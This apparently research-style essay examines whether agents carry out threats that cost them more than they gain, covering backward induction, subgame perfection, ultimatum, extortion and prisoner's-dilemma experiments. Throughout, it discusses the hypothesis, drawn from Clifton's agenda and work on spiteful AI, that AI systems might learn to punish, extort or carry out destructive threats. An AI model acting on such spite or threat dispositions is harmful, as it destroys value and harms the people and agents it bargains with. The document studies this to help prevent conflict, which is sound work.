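# Whether AI systems will carry out threats that cost them more than they gain

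## The threat game and the question it raises about AI

A threat is a pledge to harm someone unless they do what the threatener wants. States threaten sanctions and air strikes, kidnappers threaten hostages, and extortionists threaten to publish stolen files. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev points out in *National Security Strategy* (2014) that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. The threatener need do nothing more if the other side complies, but if it refuses, the threatener has to choose between letting the matter drop and accepting a loss to inflict harm that can no longer change anyone's mind.

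Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, predicts that a rational agent in a one-off encounter will not carry out a threat if doing so would leave it worse off. People often carry out such threats anyway. Some AI systems learn from people or act under their supervision, while others learn by playing against one another, and either process might pass on this human habit or remove it.

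### A threat as a game

Take two players, a threatener and a target. The threatener demands something worth 10, say a sum of money, and threatens a harm that would cost the target 30 and would cost the threatener 2 to inflict. The two meet once, both know these figures, and nobody else will hear what happened. The encounter runs through at most three decisions (the threatener's payoff comes first, then the target's):

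```
Threatener
├── makes no threat ........................   0,   0
└── threatens
    └── Target
        ├── gives in .......................  10, −10
        └── refuses
            └── Threatener
                ├── backs down .............   0,   0
                └── carries out the threat .  −2, −30
```

Game theorists solve such a tree by working backward from the last decision, a method they call backward induction. At that decision, the threatener gets −2 if it carries out the threat and 0 if it backs down. Carrying out the threat cannot undo the refusal, so the threatener backs down. The target can work out in advance that it would lose 10 by giving in and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. The threatener can work that out too, and sees that making a threat will bring it 0, the same as staying silent. If making the threat takes any effort, staying silent is better. The size of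 the harm doesn't affect this result, since raising the target's loss from 30 to 3,000 still leaves the threatener choosing between −2 and 0.

Nash equilibrium, the best-known idea in game theory, is too weak to establish this result. A strategy is a plan for every decision a player might face, and a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the threatener plans to threaten and, if refused, to carry out the threat, while the target plans to give in. The target would lose 30 instead of 10 by refusing, and the threatener already collects 10, the most the game offers. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though it depends on an act the threatener would not want to perform if the target refused.

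The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) that Nash equilibrium requires good choices only along the path that play follows. In this equilibrium, play never reaches the last decision. The economist Reinhard Selten fixed this problem in 1965 with a stricter condition. A subgame is the part of a game that begins at some decision and includes everything after it, and an equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans also form a Nash equilibrium within every subgame. After a refusal, the subgame consists of a single choice by the threatener, and carrying out the threat is the worse option. Karl-Göran Mäler called such threats empty in the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize that Selten shared. A subgame-perfect agent is one whose plan is its best choice at every point of the game, including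 points it does not expect to reach. Such an agent never carries out the threat in the one-shot game, and it gains nothing by threatening if the target knows what kind of agent it is.

Targets are often unsure whether the threatener will execute. Let *q* be the probability the target assigns to execution. The target loses 30*q* on average if it refuses and 10 if it gives in, so it should give in whenever *q* is above one third. A threat is credible when the target has reason to expect execution, and in this game a probability just above one third is enough. A perfectly rational threatener can therefore profit from a bluff, provided the target thinks it might be facing somebody less rational. A threatener can also risk more than it needs to by making execution certain. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences was honouring, recommended threats that leave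 something to chance, because a modest risk of war may deter an enemy while exposing the threatener to a smaller expected loss. In the threat game, if the threatener could bind itself to execute with probability 0.4, the target would expect to lose 12 by refusing, which is still more than 10, and the threatener's own expected loss after a refusal would fall from 2 to 0.8.

### The ultimatum game

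Much of the laboratory evidence on the last move of the threat game comes from the ultimatum game, in which nobody states a threat. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. If players care only about money, backward induction predicts that the responder will accept any positive amount, so the proposer will offer as little as possible. In experiments, however, people turn down low offers. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) wrote that the case for the prediction looks ironclad at first glance, but that experimenters had refuted it too many times for anyone to keep doubting the data.

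Rejecting an offer has the same structure as carrying out a threat. The responder moves last and can harm the proposer, so the responder is the threatener and the proposer is the target. The responder implicitly demands a decent share. The proposer refuses that demand by making a low offer, and the responder carries out the threat by rejecting it. The match is exact if the sum to be divided is 32 and the proposer can offer only 12 or 2.

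| Threat game | Ultimatum game over 32 | Responder (threatener) receives | Proposer (target) receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | Proposer offers 12, responder accepts | 12 | 20 |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | Proposer offers 2, responder accepts | 2 | 30 |
| Target refuses, threatener executes | Proposer offers 2, responder rejects | 0 | 0 |

The baseline in the threat game is the outcome in which the responder accepts the low offer. Relative to that baseline, a generous offer moves 10 from the proposer to the responder, and a rejection leaves the responder 2 worse off and the proposer 30 worse off.

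The ultimatum game resembles the threat game more closely in its payoffs than in its situation. Its rules give the responder the power to reject, so a rejection is evidence about carrying out threats but not about willingness to make them. By most people's standards, a proposer who keeps 30 out of 32 has behaved badly, but an extortion victim who refuses to pay has done nothing wrong. Someone who would punish the greedy proposer might therefore feel no urge to punish the victim. For these reasons, results from the ultimatum game apply more readily to threats that defend a share or a border than to extortion.

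### Clifton's question

Jesse Clifton connects this experiment to AI in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to avoid conflict between advanced AI systems. "Transformative" AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

In the agenda, Clifton notes that human responders typically refuse unfair splits, and treats this as equivalent to carrying out the threat in the one-shot game. Carrying out such a threat is irrational by the standard of subgame perfection, but Clifton suggests that two kinds of AI system may still do it.

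One is the human-in-the-loop system, in which a person sets, approves, vetoes or trains the AI's decisions. Clifton includes AI tools under human control and agents that get their aims from people by seeking an overseer's approval, imitating a demonstrator or inferring what the demonstrator wants. Clifton does not expect human overseers to bargain by rational strategies in any systematic way, and their responses would determine how a conflict ended.

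The other is a system produced by multi-agent training, in which an agent learns by interacting with other learning agents. Human bargaining habits developed through long biological and cultural interaction, and a training process that resembles evolution might produce similar heuristics, such as "punish unfair treatment", which the agent applies without working out the payoff in each case. Clifton is more tentative here, hedging the suggestion with both "may" and "perhaps". A later part of the agenda lists as an open research question whether such training will lead agents to accept losses to punish those who seem to act unfairly.

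The answer matters because carrying out a threat destroys value. When the target gives in, it transfers 10 to the threatener and there is no combined loss, but when the threatener carries out the threat, the two together lose 32. The agenda treats executed threats, like war, as an inefficiency, and warns that losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously as the parties become more capable.

A disposition to carry out threats can also help the threatener, however. If every target recognises the disposition and gives in, the threatener gains 10 each time and never loses the 2 from carrying out a threat. It loses when targets don't recognise the disposition or refuse anyway. People can signal this disposition, especially through anger, but Clifton notes that AI systems lack such evolved signals. An AI that had learned the human habit of carrying out threats, but couldn't signal it, might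 therefore take the losses and get little deterrence in return.

### Reputation and binding commitment

Carrying out a threat is often rational even when it looks irrational. The most common reason is that the parties, or others who are watching, will meet again. In the threat game, a threatener who loses 2 by carrying out a threat today comes out ahead if doing so raises the chance that one later target gives in by more than 20 percentage points, since a target giving in is worth 10. Reputation, in its strict sense, means taking a loss now to change what future targets expect. Slantchev describes it as weighing the loss from acting against a whole stream of future losses, and lists three requirements: the players must care enough about the future, the interaction must be likely to last, and a reputation earned in one dispute must carry over to others. Slantchev judges all three difficult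 to achieve.

In theory, a known final round removes the reputational reason to carry out a costly threat. No later rounds remain to influence, so a subgame-perfect threatener backs down. Everyone foresees this, so carrying out a threat in the second-to-last round can't make the threatener more feared in the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people seldom reason that far ahead, and uncertainty about the other side's motives can make reputation matter for a while. The final round is still useful to an experimenter, because carrying out a threat there can't be an investment in reputation.

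To make a binding commitment, the threatener takes a step, before the target chooses, that removes the option of backing down or attaches a penalty to it. Suppose the threatener deposits 3 with a third party and forfeits it if it fails to carry out a refused threat. After a refusal it chooses between −2 and −3, so it does better by carrying out the threat. The target sees this and gives in. Slantchev sorts the methods by how they restrict choice: automatic systems that retaliate without further human decision, delegation to somebody less inclined to relent, and the military practice of burning the bridges behind one's own army. In a worked example, each of two countries can escalate or hold back. If both escalate, both lose 5. If only one escalates, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. When neither has committed and each randomises, a country can expect −0.2. A country that first destroys its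 option of holding back, where the other can see, gets 1.

The danger is that both sides commit, or that the signal of commitment arrives late. Slantchev's historical example is the summer of 1914, when Russia and Germany had mobilisation plans that their armies could hardly stop once they had begun. Clifton gives a numerical threat game with the same weakness. The threatener decides at the outset whether to commit, and cannot reconsider if the target refuses. Compliance transfers 5 from the target to the threatener, while carrying out the threat costs the target 10 and the threatener 2. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the threatener makes the threat and the target gives in; in the other, the target stands firm and the threatener makes no threat. If the threatener expects the first and the target expects the second, the target refuses and the threatener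 carries out the threat, even though both players are rational.

People seem to exploit commitment less than they could. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), subjects could make binding commitments before an ultimatum game. Responders used these commitments to their advantage, but less than theory predicts.

AI complicates the threat game because handing a decision to a machine can itself be a binding commitment. Slantchev's examples of delegation include letting computers play out a war and giving up the choice altogether. If a person orders an AI agent to retaliate and ensures that nobody can recall the order, the retaliation is evidence of the person's strategy but not of what the agent would have done if free to choose.

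Writing about nuclear deterrence in 1984, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, because the intention prevents the attack, then it is rational to retaliate if the attack comes. David Lewis rejected this step in *Devil's Bargains*, holding that whether the intention is rational and whether the act is rational are separate questions. In the threat game, the intention may be worth 10, but the act is still worth −2. Subgame perfection also separates the two, since it judges each choice by what follows from that point on. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up the claim for threats but kept it for assurances, such as a promise to cooperate if the other side does. This leaves the standard verdict on the one-shot threat in place, at least for an agent that cares only about the payoffs in the tree.

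### Is it irrational to want revenge?

Some agents care about more than those payoffs. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define a spiteful agent as one with an intrinsic motive, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. They call this motive vengefulness when it is directed at those who seem to have done wrong, and they distinguish it from punishing as a means to something else. In the threat game, a little spite is enough to make the threatener prefer to carry out the threat. Doing so loses it 2 and loses the target 30, so it prefers execution if it values each unit of the target's loss at more than one fifteenth of a unit of its own.

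Anger can have the same effect without any standing wish to harm. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, model it in a game where the first player can share, which leaves 7 for that player and 13 for the second, or grab, which leaves 17 and 3 unless the second player punishes and reduces both to nothing. In their model frustration is the gap between what a player expected and the best that player can still get. The angry player's utility is then

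own money − θ × frustration × the other's money,

where θ measures how much anger moves that player. A second player who expected sharing has a frustration of 13 − 3 = 10. Accepting the grab yields 3 − 170θ and punishing yields 0, so the player punishes if θ is above about 0.018. A second player who expected the grab all along feels no frustration and takes the 3. This gives words a power that they lack in standard theory. If the second player threatens to punish, and comes to expect that the first will believe it and share, the disappointment of a grab grows, and the threat can make itself credible.

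People have long disagreed about whether this behaviour is irrational. In *Subgame Perfect Application*, their lecture slides on ultimatum bargaining, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham offer two explanations: either rejections violate rationality, or the theorist has written down the wrong payoffs, because people value equity or feel emotions. On the second explanation, the responder is rational, because if the payoffs include anger, solving the game backward from its last move makes rejection the best choice. Clifton applies this idea to machines in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* Conflict that looks ruinous to an observer may do little harm by the agent's own preferences, if the agent is spiteful or would rather punish forever than settle for less than it asked. Clifton thinks conflict is unlikely to have no downside at all for an agent, but milder versions of these preferences would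 still lead it to fight in more cases.

If a theorist may add a taste for whatever a person did, the second reading can explain any choice, and no choice can count as a mistake. The reading is useful only if it makes predictions that could fail. Dufwenberg and colleagues test such a prediction by asking subjects what they expect and checking whether disappointed players punish more. In *Testing Subgame Perfection Apart From Fairness in Ultimatum Games*, Andreoni and Blanchard (2002) instead embedded the bargaining in a tournament designed so that fairness could not influence behaviour, to see whether subgame perfection still failed.

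For AI, it is practical to measure costs in material terms, which means money for people and points or reward for artificial agents. "Irrational" then means only that the agent ended up materially worse off, without a later gain to make up for it. By that standard, carrying out a threat for revenge is irrational even if the agent got what it wanted. The standard ignores motive because the target loses the same amount either way and an AI system's motives are hard to establish. Motive does affect what happens next, since an agent that follows a crude rule may stop once it works out the payoffs, while one that values the harm has no reason to. Macé and colleagues focus on spite because they expect preferences to outlast other features of an agent's behaviour. Designers can also add a fairness bonus to an agent's reward, and punishing unfairness may then raise its score. In that case, the material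 cost is what the agent gave up in the underlying game, before the bonus.

### What an experiment has to show

An experiment helps answer Clifton's question to the extent that it shows whether the agent lost something by punishing, whether it gained from the punishment later, and whether it was free to stop.

The cost of carrying out a threat should be measured against what the agent would have had by backing down at that moment. A responder who rejects 2 out of 32 loses 2, no matter how much more a fair offer would have brought. If punishing costs the agent nothing, or the rules compensate the agent for it, the result provides little evidence about threats that cost more than they gain.

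A later gain is harder to rule out, particularly with agents that learn. Two people who meet once and anonymously will not interact again, but two learning agents may play thousands of rounds. A punishment that loses points in one round can teach the other agent to behave better in later rounds, and so gain points over the whole of training. Better evidence comes from punishment of a partner the agent will not meet again and whose later behaviour cannot benefit it, or from punishment in a round the agent knows is the last.

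An agent is not free to stop if somebody has ordered it to punish or if it has bound itself beforehand. Its freedom is also in doubt under the strategy method, a common laboratory procedure in which subjects state in advance how they would respond to each possible move. Such an answer is closer to a commitment than to a decision made after a refusal. Dufwenberg and colleagues avoid the method because what a frustrated person wants when deciding may differ from what the same person would have planned.

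The one-shot ultimatum game does well on every criterion when strangers play it for real money and the responder decides after seeing the offer. A responder who rejects the offer gives up money, will not deal with that proposer again, and could have accepted.

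## Why people carry out threats at a cost to themselves

### How often people reject low offers

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) describes the first ultimatum experiment, in which 21 pairs of people divided 4 or 10 German marks. The average offer was 37% of the sum, seven proposers offered exactly half, and nobody offered a mark or less, according to the lecture slides of Falk, *Experimental and behavioral economics*. When the players returned a week later, now familiar with the game, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half. Responders rejected five of the 21 offers, even though this left them with nothing.

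Most later subjects were university students in industrialised countries, so rejection might have been a local habit. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports results of the game from 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, wage workers in Accra and, for comparison, Americans in Missouri. Anonymous players divided a day's local wage and played only once. Overall, 56.5% of responders refused an offer of 10% of the sum. In every population, rejections became rarer as the offer rose towards half.

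The populations differed greatly in how readily they rejected low offers. Fewer than 15% of responders refused the 10% offer in five societies, including the Samburu and the Tsimane of Bolivia, but more than 60% did in four others. A proposer who knew the local rejection rates would have earned the most on average by offering 10% in eight of the populations and 50% in two. Differences between populations accounted for about a third of the variation in the lowest offer that people would accept. Age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth explained only another 7%. A willingness to punish at a cost seems to be common to human societies, but its strength depends heavily on where people grew up.

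Responders in this study answered by the strategy method, committing themselves before they learned the real offer. A commitment can influence the other side only if they see it, and the proposers made their offers without seeing the responders' answers. The responders were therefore giving up money for no strategic gain, even if they decided more calmly than someone who had just received an insulting offer.

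Henrich and colleagues also studied punishment by people who had not been wronged themselves. One player divided a day's wage with a passive second player. A third player, who held half a day's wage, could pay a fifth of it to take three times that amount from the divider. When the divider kept everything, two thirds of third players were willing to pay, with the share ranging from about 28% among the Tsimane and the Hadza to over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*. Punishing on one's own behalf may be the more basic habit. Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2010) report in *The 'spiteful' origins of human cooperation* that people in smaller societies give less away when they are free to keep everything, but are no less likely to punish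 a low offer made to themselves.

### What happens when rejection is expensive

Someone who refuses a tenth of a day's wage gives up little, but carrying out a threat that matters in politics or business may mean giving up far more. For years the evidence suggested that the size of the stakes made little difference. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1999), Cameron raised the sum to three times what the average participant in Indonesia spent in a month. Responders became more willing to accept a given percentage, but some still rejected offers.

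Because proposers seldom make very low offers, those earlier studies gave experimenters few chances to see whether anybody would refuse a small share of a large sum. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, therefore designed their experiment in villages in northeast India to nudge proposers towards low offers, and varied the sum from 20 to 20,000 rupees. According to a 2015 outline of the results, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, responders still refused more than a quarter of the offers when the sum was about a month's income, but refused one offer in 24 when it was about a year's income.

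One in 24 gives only a rough estimate of the rate, which could be as high as about a fifth. But the direction is clear, and Andersen and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage when the stakes are high. The villagers seemed to treat punishment as something they paid for, and they punished less as it cost them more, though the amount had to become very large before nearly all of them stopped.

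### Envy and the fair share

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed what became the best-known explanation for rejections, inequity aversion. People care about money, they suggested, but also dislike unequal outcomes, particularly when they are the ones with less. With two players, utility is

own money − *a* × (amount by which the player is behind) − *b* × (amount by which the player is ahead).

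The envy weight *a* measures how much it hurts to have less than the other player, and the guilt weight *b* measures how much it hurts to have more. Only one applies at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *b* is no larger than *a*. They also assumed that *b* is below 1, which means nobody would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead.

Suppose that a proposer offers a share *s* of a sum of 1, where *s* is less than half. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − *s*, and the responder is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting is therefore worth *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0. The responder rejects if *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) is negative, which rearranges to

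*s* < *a* / (1 + 2*a*).

Someone without envy accepts any offer, while someone with an envy weight of 1 rejects any share below one third. The threshold stays below one half however large the envy weight is, so nobody rejects an equal split.

The same utility function applies to the threat game, in which carrying out the threat costs the threatener *c* and the target *h*. Take a threatener who is poorer than the target, and would remain so afterwards. Execution narrows the gap between them by *h* − *c*. The threatener gains *a*(*h* − *c*) in relief from envy and pays *c*, and so carries out the threat if

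*a* > *c* / (*h* − *c*).

With the figures used earlier, a cost of 2 and a harm of 30, the threshold is 2/28, or about 0.07, so very little envy is enough to make a person carry out the threat. An ultimatum game over 32 has the same threshold when the offer is 2, because a responder who accepts ends up 28 behind the proposer.

A threatener who is richer than the target has no such motive. Carrying out the threat would cost 2 and put the threatener another 28 ahead, which the threatener would at best be indifferent to and at worst feel guilty about. The same is true if the two start with equal wealth. Inequity aversion therefore predicts that a poor threatener will carry out the threat against a rich target and that a rich threatener will back down. If the target is richer by less than 28, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener ahead, so the threatener needs more envy to do it.

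The theory doesn't fit some of the data. Its rejection threshold doesn't depend on the size of the sum, so it predicts the same rejection rate for a given share of 20 rupees as for that share of 20,000. It also can't explain rejections of offers above half, because a responder with a guilt weight below 1 would always accept them. In six of the 14 non-student populations that Henrich and colleagues studied, people became more likely to refuse as offers rose from half to the whole sum. In two of them, half or more refused an offer of the whole sum. Henrich and colleagues argue that these people understood the game, so their refusals point to local norms about gifts or obligations that a simple dislike of inequality leaves out.

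### Anger at a disappointed expectation

Inequity aversion depends only on who ends up with what, while anger also depends on what a person expected. In a theory by Pierpaolo Battigalli, Martin Dufwenberg and Alec Smith, frustration makes harming the other player attractive. Their formula gives a different prediction for the threat game than inequity aversion does.

A threatener who was certain that the target would pay expected to gain 10. After the refusal, the best possible outcome is 0, so the threatener's frustration is 10. Carrying out the threat costs 2 and takes 30 from the target. Each unit taken is worth θ × 10 to the angry threatener, where θ is sensitivity to anger. The threatener carries out the threat if θ × 10 × 30 exceeds 2, which means a θ above 1/150. Someone who thought payment was 50% likely, and meant to back down if refused, has a frustration of 5 and would need to be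 twice as sensitive to carry out the threat. Relative wealth doesn't affect the calculation, so a rich extortionist who took payment for granted might be more dangerous than a poor one who expected a refusal.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the theory with 294 people at Virginia Tech, using several versions of the game in which the first player shares or grabs and the second can punish a grab. In every version, an unpunished grab earned the first player 10 dollars more than sharing. In half of the sessions, the second player could first send a typed message of up to 140 characters. People played 20 rounds with changing, anonymous partners and received the money from one round chosen at random. Each session had only seven to ten pairs, so the same two people met more than once, but they couldn't recognise each other and so couldn't build personal reputations.

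The experimenters also varied the price of punishment. The table gives the results of the basic game without messages. The envy weights follow from the threshold in the previous part.

| Second player gets if the first shares | Cost of punishing a grab | Loss to the first player | Envy weight needed to punish | Grabs punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | $1 | $19 | 0.06 | 65% |
| $12 | $2 | $18 | 0.13 | 48% |
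| $13 | $3 | $17 | 0.21 | 38% |
| $14 | $4 | $16 | 0.33 | 23% |
| $15 | $5 | $15 | 0.50 | 8% |

Punishment becomes much rarer as it becomes more expensive, but the split that sharing produces also changes from row to row. Sharing left the second player with 11 of the 20 dollars in the version where punishment was cheapest and 15 in the version where it was most expensive. A second player who punished a grab in the cheapest version was defending a nearly equal split, while in the most expensive version the demand was as greedy as the grab itself. The fall from 65% to 8% may therefore reflect a weaker grievance as well as a higher price.

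When second players could write, over half of their messages contained a threat to punish. In the basic game, first players defied 137 threats. Second players carried out 59 of these (43%), at a real cost to themselves, and took the money in the other cases. After messages without a threat, they punished 18% of grabs. The figures were similar, at 43% and 23%, in a longer version where the first player had to grab twice and the message came between the two grabs. These are among the most direct measurements of how often people carry out threats.

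It is harder to tell whether making the threat caused the punishment. People who described themselves as willing to punish unfair treatment sent more threats, and might have punished without making one. Dufwenberg and colleagues still found an association between threatening and punishing after controlling for subject, price and round. But second players punished 30% of grabs whether or not the rules allowed messages. The experimenters suspect a selection effect, because a threat that works prevents the grab and so removes a likely punisher from the count. Second players' advance estimates in the basic game support this explanation. They put their chance of punishing a grab at 38% without messages and 45% with them.

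The evidence on expectations also favours the anger theory, though less decisively. Second players who had thought sharing more likely were more inclined to punish a grab, even when the experimenters allowed for threats. Neither self-interest nor inequity aversion can explain this, because under both theories the player's earlier beliefs no longer matter after the grab. But the intention to punish might instead cause the expectation. A second player who intends to punish has good reason to expect the first player to share, and the link between expectation and punishment disappears once the analysis controls for the second player's own plan.

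After the session, second players rated how angry a grab made them on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 4.6 for the basic game and 5.4 for a second grab in the longer game, after the message. Players who rated their anger above 5 punished more often. Because they gave the ratings after making their choices, some may have reported whatever level of anger would justify those choices.

*Do Negative Emotions Explain Punishment in Power-to-Take Game Experiments?* (Galeotti, 2015) gives a reason to doubt that anger explains all punishment. In the power-to-take game, one player claims a percentage of another's money, and the victim can destroy some or all of it before the transfer. If the claim is 80%, destroying a dollar costs the victim 20 cents and the claimant 80 cents. If the claim is 20%, it costs the victim 80 cents and the claimant 20 cents. Larger claims therefore make punishment cheaper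 for the victim as well as provoking more of it. Galeotti attributes about 70% of the punishment in earlier studies to this difference in cost, and finds that emotions still matter when the difference is removed, though victims destroy much less. The ultimatum game has the same feature. Rejecting an offer of 10% of the sum costs the responder that 10% and the proposer 90%, while rejecting an offer of 40% costs them 40% and 60%.

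Read literally, the anger formula also predicts more rejections at high stakes, but in the Indian villages there were fewer. If every sum in a game is a hundred times larger, the cost of punishing, the harm and the frustration all grow a hundredfold. The formula multiplies harm by frustration to get the benefit of punishing, so the benefit grows ten thousandfold. Anger may well explain why people punish, but its force does not seem to grow in proportion to the money they lose.

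### Emotions as a guarantee of threats

In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that anger survived evolution, even though it can make people throw money away, because it makes their threats believable. Someone in a rage doesn't calculate whether carrying out a threat is worth the loss, so a target who knows this has a reason to give in. Hirshleifer distinguished such passions, which respond to what the other party has done, from a settled liking or dislike of that party. Anger suits a threat because it is conditional, leading people to harm a target who refuses but not one who complies.

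Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), focusing more on how the target learns that someone has a hot temper. A temper that nobody can detect only harms the person who has it. Frank pointed to signs that are hard to fake, such as facial expressions that depend on muscles most people can't control at will. If anyone could imitate these signs, cool-headed bluffers would, and targets would start to ignore them.

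The threat game shows how reliable the signs of a hot temper need to be. Suppose the target recognises the threatener's temper with probability *r* and gives in, and otherwise refuses and suffers the harm. The threatener's expected gain is 10*r* − 2(1 − *r*), which is positive if *r* is above one sixth. The threatener can therefore gain from the temper even if almost five in six targets misread it. If carrying out the threat meant losing 10 instead of 2, targets would have to recognise the temper more than half the time.

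People respond to threats even when they can't see or hear the person making them. The threats at Virginia Tech were typed and anonymous, yet in the basic game first players put the chance of punishment at 60% when messages were possible, compared with 41% when they weren't. They overestimated the danger, since second players planned on average to punish 45% of the time. Overall, sharing rose from 41% to 58% of games. Being able to send messages left second players richer on average, even counting punishments, and left first players poorer. Clifton points out that AI systems lack evolved signs of anger, but here words alone were enough to change behaviour among strangers who knew they were dealing with people. The experiment doesn't show whether targets would believe a machine's threats as readily.

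Anonymous experiments can't show what anger evolved to do. After Henrich and colleagues published their work, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objected in *Science* that ancestral groups were small and everybody in them knew everybody else. Tooby thought anonymous punishment would have been too rare for selection to have adapted people to it, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. On this view, a responder who rejects a stranger's offer is applying a rule that works well among neighbours, where a reputation for being a pushover is harmful. Hirshleifer and Frank could accept much of this, because an emotion that works by overriding calculation will also override it when nobody is watching.

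How to prevent people from carrying out threats depends on which explanation is right. If the cause is anger, a delay before the decision might help, which is relevant to the evidence on human oversight. If the cause is envy over a lasting difference in wealth, the envy would remain after the delay.

### Is rejecting an offer the same as carrying out a threat?

Clifton's equivalence rests on matching payoffs, so it holds only for players who care about nothing but money. Envy depends on who is ahead, and a responder offered 2 out of 32 is far behind, while an extortionist may be well ahead of the victim. The responder also has a grievance that the extortionist lacks.

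*Extortion in the laboratory* (Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter, 2011) reports an experiment in which people made demands to which they had no claim. In each of 15 rounds, one player demanded tribute from the other, who could pay or refuse, and the first player could punish a refusal. Backward induction predicts that no one will punish or pay, yet most victims paid. The demanders punished refusals, and did so more often and more severely as they gained experience.

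Two findings by Bolle and colleagues count against the idea that demanders punish in early rounds only as an investment in later tribute. Victims either ignored punishment or reacted badly to it, so the investment had a poor return. Demanders also did not learn to punish less, as they should have if they were learning to make money from the game. Bolle and colleagues find the behaviour compatible with linear spite, in which a player, without any provocation, becomes steadily less satisfied as the other's money rises, no matter which of them is ahead.

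Andrighetto, Grieco and Conte (2015), in *Fairness and Compliance in the Extortion Game*, found a milder pattern among 171 students in Rome, who played in groups of one extorter and two victims. The victims earned tokens by answering three quiz questions in each round. The extorter, whom the instructions called player A, demanded part of their earnings, and each victim decided how much to hand over. The extorter could then delete one, two or three of a victim's questions for the next round, at a cost of 10 tokens per question. The same three people played together for ten rounds, and the extorter could not punish anyone in the last round.

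Extorters demanded between 32% and 48% of their victims' earnings, depending on the version of the game, and received about a third of what they asked for. The published version of the study, *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* (Andrighetto and Grieco, 2020), describes punishment as rare and puts it below 30% of cases. But the researchers' own counts give 388 punishments in 1,137 cases, or 34%, and those cases include the last round, when extorters couldn't punish. Most victims paid something, so this figure doesn't show how often extorters punished outright refusals. Still, extorters paid to punish in about a third of cases, although they had suffered no wrong by any ordinary standard.

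The extorters might have hoped to profit from punishing their victims. Each deleted question raised the share of the demand that the victim paid in the next round by about 6 percentage points. With average demands of 31 to 42 tokens, that is roughly 2 extra tokens a round. Deleting a question cost 10 tokens, so the effect would have had to last about five rounds for the extorter to break even. The punished victim also earned less in the next round and so had less to hand over. If extorters punished as an investment, they should have stopped as the remaining rounds ran out, but Andrighetto and Grieco found no significant decline in punishment once they left out the last round.

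The design also happens to test whether envy, or inequity aversion, explains the punishment. In two versions of the game, extorters answered quiz questions too, earned about as much as their victims before taking anything, and ended up ahead. In the other two, extorters had no income except what they took, and ended up well behind. If envy were the explanation, mainly the poorer extorters would punish. They demanded more than the richer ones but punished no more often. The punishment rates in the four versions, calculated from the counts, were all between 32% and 37%. Envy therefore can't be the main reason the richer extorters punished.

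Fairness still played a part, since extorters who thought a large demand was fair also demanded more. Someone who believes they are owed the tribute may see a refusal as a wrong, and punish it as indignantly as a responder in an ultimatum game rejects a low offer. Threateners find it harder than outsiders do to distinguish extorting a share from defending one.

Together, the two extortion experiments support a weaker version of Clifton's equivalence. People do punish refusals of demands they had no right to make, so the behaviour isn't limited to defenders. However, the players in both experiments met again, so neither isolates this behaviour as cleanly as the one-shot ultimatum game does. The strongest evidence from single encounters with strangers still comes from people protecting something they could think of as theirs.

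Other experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain in any one round by defecting. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can extort the other by cooperating just often enough that the other's best reply is always to cooperate, while taking most of the benefit. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds against computer programs without telling them they faced a computer. Some programs were extortionate, while others were generous and let the human come out ahead.

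Full cooperation would have earned the students the most money in every version, but they cooperated in 68% of rounds with the generous programs and 34% with the extortionate ones. By the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion had stopped cooperating altogether. Against the harshest program, cutting cooperation by ten percentage points cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues point out that the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating, which counts against the explanation that students failed to work out the best reply. Over half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. The extortionate programs outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous programs did.

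These students were the targets, so their losses didn't come from carrying out a threat. They resemble the ultimatum responder more than the extortionist, and they show how much people will pay to avoid being exploited. Human extortioners in this game have mostly had a financial reason to persist. In Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of 29 players who held more power than their partners extorted them. They earned 27.1 cents a round, while the others earned 22.1. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, offered a 10-euro bonus for coming out ahead. Their extortioners didn't become more cooperative when partners resisted. They earned less from the game itself than generous players did, but the bonus more than made up the difference.

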